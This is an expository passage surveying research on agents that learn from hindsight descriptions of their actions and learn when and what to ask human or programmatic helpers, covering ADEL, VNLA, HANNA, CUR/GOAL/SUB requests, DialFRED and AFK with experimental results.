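An untrained agent wanders about, and a description of aimless wandering resembles nothing that anyone would request. ILIAD leaves open how the agent should choose its executions. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, ADEL, adds an exploring policy that ignores the request but behaves plausibly. In a house, for example, it follows the shortest path to a random place two to six moves away. ADEL runs as follows:

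1. Start with an untrained policy π_θ, an empty store of examples and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1.
2. Receive a start state s₁ and a request d*.
3. Draw an execution e from the mixture λP_ω(e | s₁) + (1 − λ)P_θ(e | s₁, d*), where P_ω comes from the exploring policy and P_θ from the current one.
4. Obtain the teacher's description d of the execution.
5. Add the pair (e, d) to the store.
6. Choose the weights θ that maximize the sum of log π_θ(a | s, d) over every state s and action a in the stored executions.
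7. Reduce λ by a constant factor and return to step 2.

Step 6 is a maximum-likelihood update, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible given their descriptions. If the policy gave each of the five actions in the bedroom episode a probability of 0.2, that episode would contribute 5 × ln 0.2, or about −8.0, to the sum. Raising each probability to 0.8 would increase the contribution to about −1.1.

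The reason for the mixture in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule:

P(e | s₁, d) ∝ P(e | s₁) · P(d | e)

The probability that an execution is the right response to a request depends on how often people want that execution from that starting point and how likely they would be to describe it with those words. The teacher's answers show how people describe executions, but the agent has to estimate how often people want each one. The exploring policy provides a rough initial estimate. Once the current policy has learned something, its attempts at real requests provide a better one. If most people want the robot to go to the kitchen, an agent that explored every room equally would collect mostly irrelevant descriptions.

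In ILIAD, the teacher describes every episode, so the agent doesn't decide whether to ask. It influences only what the teacher describes. ADEL doesn't limit or penalize queries, and it has no rule for skipping a description that would add no information.

### What the theory guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of ADEL converges. It trains in rounds, with a fresh batch of descriptions in each, and after t rounds

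‖P*(e | s₁) − (1/t) Σ Pₙ(e | s₁)‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) √(2 ln|A| / t)

Here P* is the distribution of executions that people want from the start state, Pₙ is the agent's distribution in round n, and |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound grows only with the logarithm of |A|, so increasing the number of actions from four to a million roughly triples it. The researchers also show that retraining on the agent's averaged behaviour produces a policy that approaches the optimal one.

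The quantity σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish actions. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix that gives the probability of each description for each action. In the box game, σ is 1 if the teacher always names the colour of the box. If the teacher names it half the time and otherwise says "you opened a box", σ is 0.5, and the agent needs four times as many rounds for the same bound. If the teacher always says "you opened a box", σ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

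The theorem covers only tasks that consist of one action, or of a sequence that the agent fixes at the start. The teacher must be perfectly consistent, using each sentence to describe an execution exactly as often as people would use it to request that execution. The proof also assumes that the agent fits its data perfectly in every round. The simplified version has no exploring policy. It starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, which is enough exploration when the whole task is one action, but in the experiments, agents without an exploring policy learned almost nothing.

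*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) examines how many descriptions an agent needs. Regret in each episode is the probability that the teacher would describe the best response with the original request, minus the probability that the teacher would describe the agent's response that way. If there are K possible responses, then for any algorithm there is a problem on which total regret over T episodes is at least √(KT)/8, with at least some fixed probability. To keep average regret below a given level, the number of episodes must therefore grow at least in proportion to K. If a response is a path of ten steps with four choices at each step, K is about a million.

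This result is compatible with ADEL's convergence theorem because the hard problems in the proof have only two possible descriptions for all K responses, so σ would be zero. Misra and colleagues also give an algorithm, LORIL, for cases where a few known features of a response determine how the teacher will describe it. Its regret depends on the number of features, not on K. LORIL favours responses that differ from those the teacher has already described, so the agent seeks informative descriptions. Its regret was 12.3% lower than the next best method's in a synthetic test and 4.8% lower in an image-selection task.

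### Navigation and word editing

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the first, an agent followed written directions through photorealistic models of houses and succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the goal. The shortest routes averaged about six moves. In the second, the agent received a word and an instruction, such as "embolden" and "replace all n with c", and had to produce "emboldec". To do this, it wrote a regular expression (a compact code for finding and replacing text) one character at a time.

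The word-editing teacher saw only words before and after the change, never the regular expressions. A single pair could be ambiguous, because "embolden → emboldec" fits both "replace n with c" and "replace the last letter with c". The teacher saw five pairs at a time, so that another pair, such as "now → cow", could rule out the wrong description.

Both teachers were programs built on language models that the researchers had trained on human-written requests. For a poor execution, each teacher generated several descriptions and kept those that led a second program to behave similarly. For a nearly correct execution, it returned a human-written request for the correct execution. Its feedback was therefore most reliable on the best attempts, which might not be true of a person's feedback.

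The comparison methods were DAgger and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm trained with either a reward for success only or a graded reward for coming close. The last column gives the number of episodes an agent needed to reach 30% success in navigation or 85% in word editing on the validation set. The teacher gave one answer per episode.

| Task | Method | Validation success | Test success | Answers needed |
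|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | DAgger | 35.6% | 32.0% | 45,000 |
| Navigation | ADEL | 32.2% | 31.9% | 406,000 |
| Navigation | REINFORCE, success only | 22.4% | 20.5% | never reached |
| Navigation | REINFORCE, graded | 11.1% | 11.3% | never reached |
| Word editing | DAgger | 92.5% | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Word editing | ADEL | 88.1% | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Word editing | REINFORCE, success only | 0.0% | 0.0% | never reached |
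| Word editing | REINFORCE, graded | 0.0% | 0.0% | never reached |

On the test sets, ADEL did about as well as DAgger in navigation and 4 percentage points worse in word editing. It needed about nine times as many episodes as DAgger for navigation and five times as many for word editing. The REINFORCE agents never learned to write a valid regular expression. ADEL had to discover correct executions among an enormous number of possibilities, while DAgger received them from the teacher, so a factor of five to nine is respectable. But ADEL still needed far too many descriptions for one person to provide. At 20 seconds per description, training the navigation agent would have taken that person about 2,250 hours.

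The exploring policy mattered in both tasks. With no exploration (λ = 0), validation success was 0.0% in navigation and 0.2% in word editing. With only exploration (λ = 1), it was 29.4% and 55.7%, and with an equal mixture (λ = 0.5), it was 32.0% and 88.0%. The main experiments kept λ at 0.5 throughout instead of reducing it as in step 7. Reducing it sped up learning but usually lowered final success slightly. One schedule cut the number of word-editing episodes from 608,000 to 368,000.

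### Who has to learn what

Nguyen and colleagues summarize the trade-off in terms of learning effort. A teacher may have to learn how to express feedback, and an agent has to learn both to interpret the feedback and to do the task.

| Protocol | Feedback | Teacher's effort to learn to give it | Agent's learning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstration | Highest | Lowest |
| Reinforcement learning | Numerical reward | None | Highest |
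| ILIAD | Description | None | Medium |

The table leaves out the work of giving feedback once the teacher knows how. ILIAD is rated "None" because people already know how to describe things, but the rating does not count the hours that hundreds of thousands of descriptions would take. The ratings also vary from person to person. Nguyen and colleagues note that a computer science student may find regular expressions easy to write, and that someone with a speech disorder may find it easier to steer a robot than to describe its path. They do not claim that any protocol is best overall.

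### Language models as describers

A language model can write more descriptions than any person could, and since 2024 several groups have used such descriptions to train agents. In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had a language model explore websites without an assigned task. Every four steps, a second copy of the model tried to name an instruction that the actions so far would have fulfilled. If it found no sensible instruction, the system abandoned the run. This produced about 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites. Training a small model on the demonstrations from the websites in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, raised its success rate on that benchmark from 1.0% to 16.3%. These scores are low by current standards, but acting first and deriving the task afterwards has become an established way to make training data. *BrowserForge* (2026) lists two other systems that do this,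 OS-Genesis and Learn-by-interact.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied the idea to failed runs, which developers usually discard. An agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit has failed, but it has made a sound comparison and would have succeeded with a higher limit. One language model wrote a new request to fit each failed run, and a different model checked that the run fulfilled it. On WebArena tasks not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 17.8% after training on successful runs alone and 26.5% when the relabelled failures were added. Adding the same failures under their original requests gave only 13.9%, so the improvement came from the new descriptions rather than the extra data.

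A false description teaches the agent to do the wrong thing. When Ding removed the filter that rejected doubtful labels, the share of accepted labels that human checkers judged invalid rose from 2.9% to 15%, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The full process cost $2.98 for 3,000 failed runs. When Ding repeated the process on the improved model's own failures, the gains shrank to 1.4 points in the second round and 0.3 in the third.

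*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines descriptions with rewards to train models that control robots. A robot instructed to "put the green container in the bowl" might put a roll of tape there instead. A vision-language model then uses the video to generate the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", and scores a group of attempts against it, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so it gets nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Under the new instruction, those attempts can receive different scores, which makes the comparison useful.

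In simulation, this method needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of the same algorithm without descriptions. On a real robot arm, its success rate rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the standard algorithm. The describing model could label an attempt as having accomplished nothing, and removing that option reduced the gains. People may need the same option, since teachers who must describe every attempt will sometimes describe an accident as an achievement.

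A description can also improve an agent without changing its weights. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025), an agent that failed to pick up a grey key noted that it had passed a grey star, and stored a plan for fetching the star in case it was later asked to. Of 40 such plans, 34 worked when the agent tried them. In a grid world, the agent collected 80% more reward than a basic language-model agent, but in a question-answering task it was less accurate than an agent that wrote general notes on its mistakes.

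These systems show that descriptions are a useful training signal, but they reveal little about asking people, because no person answers. They also start from models that already understand language, whereas ADEL's agents started with random weights and had to learn what "turn right" meant from descriptions alone.

### Telling the agent in words what to do

Teachers often mix comments on the past with instructions for the future. In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) gave agents both, in sentences such as "You seem to be heading away from the right route" and "Turn back". Agents trained without such language averaged 37.95% across four simulated benchmarks. Agents trained with both kinds of sentence averaged 47.81% when the wording was fixed and 57.95% when it varied, so varying the wording helped about as much as adding the language. Unlike ILIAD's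 descriptions, these comments judge the action, so the teacher must know the right one. In these experiments, a program produced the comments by comparing the agent's action with an expert's.

An agent can't use an instruction it doesn't understand. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) proposes teaching agents to understand simple advice first, then using that advice to teach them to understand more abstract advice. The agents eventually learn to work without advice.

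1. **Grounding.** The agent practises easy tasks with simple advice, such as which way to head, as an extra input. The coach rewards it for following the advice as well as for finishing the task.
2. **Building up.** The agent performs tasks under the simple advice, while the system also records more abstract advice that fits each moment, such as "open the blue door". A second policy learns to choose the same actions from the abstract advice alone.
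3. **Distillation.** The coach guides the agent through a new task with advice it now understands. A final policy copies the resulting actions but does not receive the advice, so it must learn to act from its observations.

The last stage is open to the imitation gap, so it would fail in the box game.

Watkins and colleagues measure human supervision in *advice units*, where each piece of advice, demonstrated action or numerical reward counts as one unit. In a set of simulated mazes, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards, including the units used in the grounding stage. Advice needed fewer units because a coach can name one point to head for and then say nothing for many steps. The measure treats all units as equally hard to provide, though Watkins and colleagues acknowledge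 that they are not.

The results were weaker elsewhere. In BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and boxes, about half of the policies for abstract advice did poorly on new tasks until the researchers trained them further with simpler advice. In two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, reinforcement learning eventually did better than advice, reaching near-perfect success after a million units. Grounding also has to save as much effort on new tasks as it takes at the start. It did so after four new tasks in the simple mazes, but might need many more with the four-legged robot.

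Watkins and colleagues also had Berkeley researchers coach agents for 30 minutes. With two people per condition, the coached four-legged robot did about as well as one that had received 3,000 more units of reward from a program. In BabyAI, with three people per condition, coaching led to slightly lower average success than demonstrating with the arrow keys. The coaches clicked on a screen to show the agent where to go, so these trials provide little evidence about spoken instructions. Only one of the advice types in the study, the BabyAI subgoals, consisted of sentences.

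The same researchers tried ILIAD's approach, with a coach who relabelled each attempt with the goal the agent had reached. It did poorly in all but the simplest environments, though they describe their version as naive and think a more sophisticated one might succeed.

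## Asking for subgoals, and for facts from a fixed menu

A person can also help a lost robot by giving it a subgoal, such as "head for the hallway first", or scene information, such as "the rice cooker is by the sink". As with activity descriptions, the person doesn't need to know the robot's commands, and the same sentence works for a robot on wheels or legs. One answer can guide many steps, since "head for the hallway" applies until the robot gets there.

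Designers usually give these agents a short menu of requests, sometimes with a single entry, which makes asking easier to learn. An agent that builds five-word questions from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10¹⁵ possible strings, nearly all of them useless. An agent with three requests can try each one often enough to learn when it helps.

### A plain signal for help

The shortest menu contains only "help". *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task of this kind, called VNLA. An agent moves through photorealistic models of real houses, sees only what its camera shows, and receives a request such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". When it signals for help, an advisor replies with a short instruction, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The budget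 allows help on about 40% of the steps, or two requests in a 20-step task.

The researchers call these replies subgoals, but each one only describes the next four best actions in words. The advisor doesn't need to learn the agent's commands but still has to work out the route.

The agent learns when to ask by imitation. During training, a program with a map of the house marks each step as a moment to ask if at least one of these is true:

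- The agent is more than 8 metres from the shortest path.
- It is nearly as likely to choose one action as another.
- It has stayed in the same place for nine steps.
- It has at least as many requests left as steps.
- It has reached the goal but is about to walk on.

At each step, a navigation network computes a tentative probability for every action. A second network takes those probabilities, the camera image and the remaining budget as input and decides whether to ask. If the agent asks, the system adds the advisor's sentence to the start of the original request, and the navigation network chooses again.

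Advice can conflict with the training labels. Suppose the advisor says "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right by mistake. Going forward is now wrong, but if the label is a different action, the agent may learn to ignore advice altogether. To avoid the conflict, the expert controls the agent during training whenever it is carrying out an instruction. But the agent then never practises recovering from an instruction it has misread.

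| When the agent asks | Success in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At every step until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned policy chooses | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the program with the map chooses | 52.3% | 35.0% |

In new houses, help at random moments added about 19 percentage points, and choosing the moments added 9 more. The agent may not have needed to learn how to choose them, though. Three of the five rules (no clear favourite among the actions, no movement, requests to spare) use only information the agent has, so it could apply them directly. Those three alone led to success rates of 51.9% and 35.5%, about the same as all five. The other two rules, which require a map, were very hard to learn. By the end of training the agent had memorized the training examples and rarely went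 wrong, so it saw few cases in which it needed help.

The researchers also tested an advisor who takes over and makes the next four moves for the agent. With takeovers alone, the agent succeeded in 51.1% of tasks in familiar houses and 32.2% in new ones. With instructions alone, it succeeded in 52.1% and 34.5%, and adding takeovers to instructions made almost no difference. The agent therefore succeeded at least as often when it carried out the advice itself, although it needed more training (100,000 rounds instead of 70,000). However, the advisor built every sentence from six stock phrases, and directions written by people are harder to follow.

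### Helpers who know only part of the building

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) used directions that people wrote for an earlier dataset. In its simulator, HANNA, helpers stand at scattered places, notice the agent only within two metres, and know only certain routes. A helper replies with written directions and a picture of the place where the agent should stop following them. That place is closer to the goal but may not be the goal itself.

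The agent again learns from a program when to ask, but this one judges each step only after the episode ends. It counts the agent as lost at a step if the agent never got any closer to its target afterwards. Judging steps during the episode would require predicting what the agent was going to do.

In new houses, the agent found the object in 8.1% of tasks without help. Asking at random raised this to 36.0%, with 6.6 requests per task, and the learned policy reached 45.4% with 4.4. With pictures but no written directions, the agent succeeded in 29.9% of tasks. An agent that followed every set of directions perfectly would have reached 79.0%, so most of the remaining failures seem to come from misunderstanding the help.

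Researchers still use the plain signal. The policy in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) learns by reinforcement learning when to alert a person, based on the robot's own progress and the outcomes of earlier interventions. *PACT* (2026) trains two ask-or-don't-ask policies for a robot assistant, one for doubts about the user's overall goal and one for doubts about details such as which object to use. With a query cost of c, the rewards are:

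| | The question was needed | The question was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| The robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the question is needed, asking brings p − c on average and not asking brings 1 − 2p. The robot should ask when p is above (1 + c)/3. If c is 0.2, for example, it should ask when p is above 40%.

### Three requests: CUR, GOAL and SUB

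If an agent signals only that it needs help, the helper has to guess what it is missing. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen and colleagues let the agent ask about its current state, its goal, or an easier subgoal. They chose these three because any task in a partially observable world has a current state and a goal, and may have useful states in between. At each step, the agent chooses one of five options.

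| Choice | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| CUR | Tell me more about where I am. | The agent receives a new description of its present state. |
| GOAL | Tell me more about my goal. | A new description replaces the one of the current target. |
| SUB | Give me an easier target. | A subgoal becomes the current target. |
| DO | (no request) | The agent makes the move it thinks best. |
| DONE | (no request) | The agent drops the current target. If that was the main goal, the episode ends. |

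The agent keeps its targets in a *goal stack*, a list in which only the top entry is active. SUB adds an entry on top, and DONE removes the top one. In the researchers' example, a robot has to find a rice cooker, so the stack starts with only the cooker. The robot chooses GOAL and learns that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. It enters a room it doesn't recognize, chooses CUR, and learns that it is in the living room, next to a couch. Still stuck, it chooses SUB, and the assistant tells it to find the statue in the hallway, which is added to the stack above the cooker. When the robot reaches the statue, DONE removes that entry, and the robot resumes looking for the cooker.

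The agent has two policies. The *execution policy* chooses how to move, given descriptions of the present place and the current target. The researchers train it first, using DAgger, and then freeze it. The *intention policy* makes the five-way choice above and is trained by reinforcement learning. It takes the execution policy's internal features and action probabilities as input, so it can learn to ask when the execution policy is uncertain.

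The intention policy tries to minimize the total of these costs:

- DO: the cost of the move
- CUR, GOAL or SUB: a constant γ for that type of request
- DONE on a subgoal: 0
- DONE on the main goal: the number of steps that still separate the agent from the goal

In the main experiments, each move or request adds a penalty of 0.01, and each step left between the agent's final position and the goal adds 1. An agent that makes 11 moves and 5 requests and stops two steps short of the goal has a total penalty of 0.16 + 2 = 2.16. A request is therefore worthwhile even if, on average, it brings the agent's final position only slightly more than a hundredth of a step closer to the goal. When the researchers raised the penalty for each move and request to 0.5, the agent gave up on the first step of every task. As they lowered it, the agent moved more and requested more subgoals, and its success rate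 rose, mostly in unfamiliar buildings.

The largest cost comes only at the end of the episode, which makes it hard to learn which earlier choices were good. The researchers therefore add a shaping term to the cost of each step:

Φ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

where Φ is the distance from the agent's state to its current target, and the primes mark the values after the step. A move towards the target immediately lowers the cost. Over a whole episode the terms add up to a constant that depends only on the starting point, so the best policy stays the same.

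### What the assistant provides

The experiments imitate a robot that trained in a simulator and then moved to a real house, where it perceives less. The execution policy learned from full descriptions, which name the room and up to 20 nearby objects. The agent then gets sparse descriptions, which omit the name of its current room and include only the 100 most common kinds of object. CUR and GOAL return the full description of a place. SUB describes a place about halfway to the current target and at most three steps away.

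The assistant is a program that answers with lists of features. Each entry gives a room, an object with its distance and direction, or a move. The agent therefore never has to interpret human phrasing such as "in the kitchen, next to a sink". However, the researchers point out that these lists omit things a camera would show, such as shapes and colours.

If the halfway place is next to the agent, the assistant gives the best next move instead. This happens whenever the current target is one or two steps away. SUB is then a request for an oracle action, and some of its benefit may come from these answers.

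### Which request helps where

The agent had to find objects in three kinds of test: starting from a new room in a familiar building, looking for a new kind of object in a familiar building, and searching a new building. It succeeded only if it stopped at the exact place the person had in mind. The request counts below are averages over all three.

| Agent | Requests per episode | New starting room | New kind of object | New building |
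|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Full description of the goal | 1.0 | 67.2% | 56.6% | 9.7% |
| Full description of each place it visits | 12.0 | 77.9% | 30.6% | 4.1% |
| Both kinds of description | 12.0 | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| CUR, GOAL and SUB at mostly random moments | 4.7 | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| CUR, GOAL and SUB at learned moments | 4.8 | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
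| As above, but the assistant answers a random request | 6.9 | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |
| Learned requests, with perfect execution of subgoals | 6.3 | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

In a familiar building, the agent benefits greatly from knowing where it is because it has already learned many routes. When it has to find a new kind of object, a description of the goal helps more. Subgoals matter most in a new building, where the agent knows neither the routes nor the layout. There, descriptions of its location and the goal together raise its success rate only to 9.4%.

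The learned policy's requests fit this pattern. It chooses GOAL once, on the first step, and CUR less and less as the episode goes on. Most of its SUB requests come in the middle, after it has tried and failed to reach the main goal directly. It makes about 3.5 times as many SUB requests in new buildings as when looking for new kinds of object in familiar ones.

The agent with mostly random timing also starts with GOAL and makes nearly the same number of each type of request. The difference between 12.7% and 19.8% in new buildings therefore comes from asking at better moments.

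Choosing the kind of answer mattered less. Nguyen and colleagues trained another agent with an assistant that answered each request with CUR, GOAL or SUB at random, regardless of which one the agent asked for. This agent still reached 16.1%, though it made about two more requests per episode. So in new buildings, an agent could get most of the improvement over 3.0% without controlling what the assistant told it.

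Even with the best learned requests, the agent failed in four out of five new buildings. With an execution policy that always reached its subgoals (last row of the table), success rose to 92.6%, and the intention policy requested only subgoals. This suggests that the ordinary agent mostly failed because it couldn't reach a target a few steps away in a building it didn't know.

### Subgoals of subgoals

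In the main experiments, the stack holds two targets, so the agent can't ask for help with a subgoal. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a stack of three, which lets the agent divide a subgoal again. In new buildings, the agent succeeded on 12.5% of validation tasks without subgoals, 21.6% with a stack of two and 33.5% with a stack of three. Part of this gain may come from oracle actions, because a subgoal is never more than three steps away and a SUB request made near one soon produces a single move.

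With the larger stack, the agent also learned to request subgoals it didn't need. When it was looking for new kinds of object, it made 4.5 subgoal requests per episode instead of 1.0, but its success rate hardly changed (78.6% instead of 77.6%). On tasks that started in a new room, its success rate fell from 86.9% to 83.2%. An agent that could not request subgoals did best on those tasks, at 92.2%, because it spent more of its requests on CUR.

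The researchers blame the critic, a network that estimates how well an episode will go from a given point. It overestimated how well episodes would go when the agent asks for a subgoal, perhaps because it could not represent the different stacks well enough. The shaping term may make these situations harder to evaluate. A subgoal request immediately brings the current target closer, which lowers the agent's penalty, and this reduction is reversed only when the agent returns to the main goal. A critic that underestimates the later increase will overvalue the request.

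### Choosing a question type and an object

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used a more specific menu. A simulated household robot receives an instruction such as "pick up the knife" when there are two knives on the table. It can ask where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn. Each question is two symbols, one for the question type and one for the object, so the 80 kinds of object in the data allow at most 240 questions. A program with access to the simulator's hidden data fills in a template to produce answers such as "The knife is silver and made of metal."

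The part of the system that asks, the *questioner*, starts by copying people. Crowd workers watched a short video of the scene, read the instruction and picked the question they thought would help most. They then watched a demonstration of the task and answered their own question. This produced 53,000 question-answer pairs. Two workers saw each task, and their choices agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that most tasks had no single obvious question to ask.

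The questioner then improves by reinforcement learning, with these rewards and penalties:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot completes the task | +1.0 |
| The robot takes a step | −0.01 |
| The questioner asks a question | −0.05 |
| The questioner asks something the program can't answer | −0.1 |

A question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points or saves more than five steps. The penalty for invalid questions discourages the questioner from asking about objects irrelevant to the task. A separate network, the *performer*, reads the instruction and the answers and moves the robot. It does not change during this stage.

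Gao and colleagues trained the questioner on the same tasks in familiar rooms that they used to test it, so only the results in new rooms are a fair measure.

| How the robot asks | Questions per task | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.3% |
| It receives every relevant answer at the start | 3.24 | 32.0% |
| A random type of question at the start | 0.81 | 27.9% |
| A random valid question when the performer is unsure | 0.52 | 29.5% |
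| Learned questions, at the start only | 0.37 | 32.7% |
| Learned questions, with a chance to ask every five steps | 0.71 | 33.6% |

The learned questioner asked less than one question per task on average and did slightly better than a robot that received all the answers. As in VNLA, even random questions gave most of the benefit. When the questioner could ask at every step and the penalties were smaller, it asked roughly 21 questions per task, 30 times as many, but success rose by only 1.1 points.

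Gao and colleagues also tested the questioner with an oracle program that left half of the location questions unanswered. The questioner shifted from asking about location (from 65% of questions to 47%) towards asking about direction (from 21% to 38%), and its success rate dropped only from 33.6% to 32.2%. A robot that asked at random couldn't adapt in this way, and its success rate fell further, from 28.4% to 26.0%.

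### Wishes the person never mentioned

So far, the person has known the way and the agent has not. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that may know more routes than the person but doesn't know everything the person wants. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre on the way. The tourist doesn't mention either because both seem unavoidable, but the agent knows about the metro, which bypasses them.

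Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. They assume that the subgoals a person leaves unstated are bottlenecks in that person's model of the world. The agent doesn't know this model exactly, so it considers a set of possible models and collects the bottlenecks from all of them. It then works out which of these bottlenecks it can visit in a single plan, and asks yes-or-no questions about whether the person wants the others as subgoals.

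The expected cost of asking about a state s is

C(s) + P(yes) · V(after yes) + P(no) · V(after no)

where C(s) is the cost of the question and V is the expected cost of all the questions that will still be necessary. V is zero once the agent has a plan that satisfies every wish the person might still have, or knows that no such plan exists. The agent asks the question with the lowest expected cost.

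Suppose the candidates are a bridge, a square and an old gate, and the gate is closed. The agent can visit the bridge and the square without asking whether the tourist cares about them, so it only needs to ask about the gate. If the tourist doesn't care about the gate, the agent has a plan, and if the tourist does, the agent knows it can't fully satisfy them. Asking about the bridge first would waste a question, because the agent would still have to ask about the gate. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always optimal to start with the places the agent can't reach.

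They compared this strategy with asking about every candidate, in four kinds of simulated grid. On 4-by-4 grids, it needed 22 to 41% fewer questions. On 8-by-8 grids, it needed about 72% fewer questions (about 3 instead of 12) in three of the four kinds, and made no difference in the fourth, which had few candidates. No people took part, and the researchers plan user studies. The method also assumes that people recognize an unstated wish when asked about it, which seems plausible for a bridge or a square but less so for a position in a large, complicated plan.

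Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave a similar problem to language models, which could ask whatever they liked. None of the models asked anything until the researchers told them to. Asking then helped in some domains and hurt in others. With one version of the prompt, Gemma identified every goal correctly in 47% of block-stacking problems, up from 11%, while Qwen fell from 43% to 32% on problems about planetary rovers. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes gave false answers or simply listed the goals.

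### What a menu leaves out

A menu covers only the needs its designer thought of. If the kitchen door is locked, an agent with CUR, GOAL and SUB can't ask where the key is. It can choose SUB, which may help if the helper notices the lock. The crowd workers who supplied questions for *DialFRED* could type their own if nothing on the list suited them, but the robot couldn't.

Nguyen and colleagues' three requests partly meet this objection, because almost any missing fact concerns the present state, the goal or something in between. But "tell me more about where I am" doesn't specify which fact the agent needs, so the helper has to choose. In the experiments, the program could avoid choosing by listing up to 20 objects with their distances and directions, which few people would be willing to do. The researchers suggest that the general requests could guide more specific ones, such as a question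 about a single feature of a place, but leave this to later work.

A designer could instead collect questions that people ask and train the agent to imitate them. Nguyen and colleagues argue against this because people's questions reflect what people don't know. In an example from their conference slides, a robot needs to know what the objects around it are, and a person replies that they never ask that. People recognize objects easily, so a collection of their questions would rarely include this one, even though a robot with poor vision may need to ask it often.

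*DialFRED* offers some support for this argument. Only 6% of the crowd workers' questions were about which way to turn, but after reinforcement learning such questions made up 21% of the robot's. Gao and colleagues did not report how well the questioner did before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much imitation alone would have held the robot back. The argument also applies only to agents that learn by copying people, so it gives no reason to keep the menu if an agent can word its own questions and learn from its rewards which are useful.

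## Learning to compose questions from reward alone

An agent that words its own questions, rather than choosing from a fixed menu such as CUR, GOAL and SUB, can ask for exactly the fact it lacks, such as where the kitchen key is. If it learns that the key is in a drawer, it can then ask which drawer. Because its questions are in words, someone watching can read what it is trying to find out. Liu and colleagues add that language gives agents access to sources that people have already built for themselves, such as databases and search engines.

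Around 2022, several groups tried to train agents to ask in this way by reinforcement learning, mostly with networks that had to learn what words meant from scratch. They found that an agent gains nothing from asking until it can use the answers. Language models have since surpassed their results, but this difficulty has not entirely gone away.

### Why agents learn not to ask

Liu and colleagues built a grid world, Q-BabyAI, in which the agent asks questions by combining a function word such as "what's" or "where's", an adjective and a noun. With 2 function words, 22 adjectives and 24 nouns, it can form 1,056 questions, but it has only 7 physical actions. Between one and seven of these questions are useful, depending on the task. The oracle also answers irrelevant questions, so an agent looking for Mary's toy can get answers about Tim's. The agent is rewarded only at the end of the task,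 long after it asks the question that made success possible.

The box game shows how these obstacles combine. Let p be the probability that the agent asks where Mary's toy is, and u the probability that it then acts on the answer instead of guessing. Its chance of success is

¼ + ¾pu

An untrained agent that picks one question at random has a p of 1/1,056. Its u is about zero because it has not yet learned that the words "blue box" refer to the blue box. Asking better questions doesn't raise the reward while u is zero, and learning to use the answers hardly raises it while p is tiny. Even an agent that used every answer perfectly would gain only about 0.0007 from asking at random. If a question subtracts more than that from the reward, or delays the reward by a step, the agent learns to stop asking and so never learns to use the answers.

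This happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments. One baseline was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with extra outputs for forming questions. By the end of training, it asked no questions in any task.

They took this baseline from *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), a set of grid worlds with scripted characters. In one of these worlds, the agent must leave a room through the correct one of four doors. Two guides offer directions, but one lies. A wizard can tell the agent which guide to trust, but only if the agent first says "Hello, how are you?" The agent must then question the honest guide, walk to the door and say "Open Sesame". It receives no reward until it has done all of this. Kovač and colleagues report that a leading deep reinforcement learning method of the time failed on their benchmark.

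### How AFK works

Liu and colleagues' own agent, AFK (short for "Asking for Knowledge"), has an addition for each of the three obstacles. A pointer reduces the number of questions, a notebook filters out irrelevant answers, and a bonus rewards good questions immediately. The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the notebook contains one group of notes, and the only note in it is the task's instruction.
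2. At each step, a network combines what the agent sees with the notes in the instruction's group. It ignores all other groups.
3. A *switch* chooses between acting and asking. If the agent acts, another part of the network picks the physical action.
4. If the agent asks, it picks a function word, an adjective and a noun. The *pointer* allows only adjectives and nouns that already appear in the instruction's group.
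5. The agent compares the oracle's reply with every note in the notebook. It merges the reply and all groups that contain a similar note into a single group. If no note is similar enough, the reply starts a group of its own.
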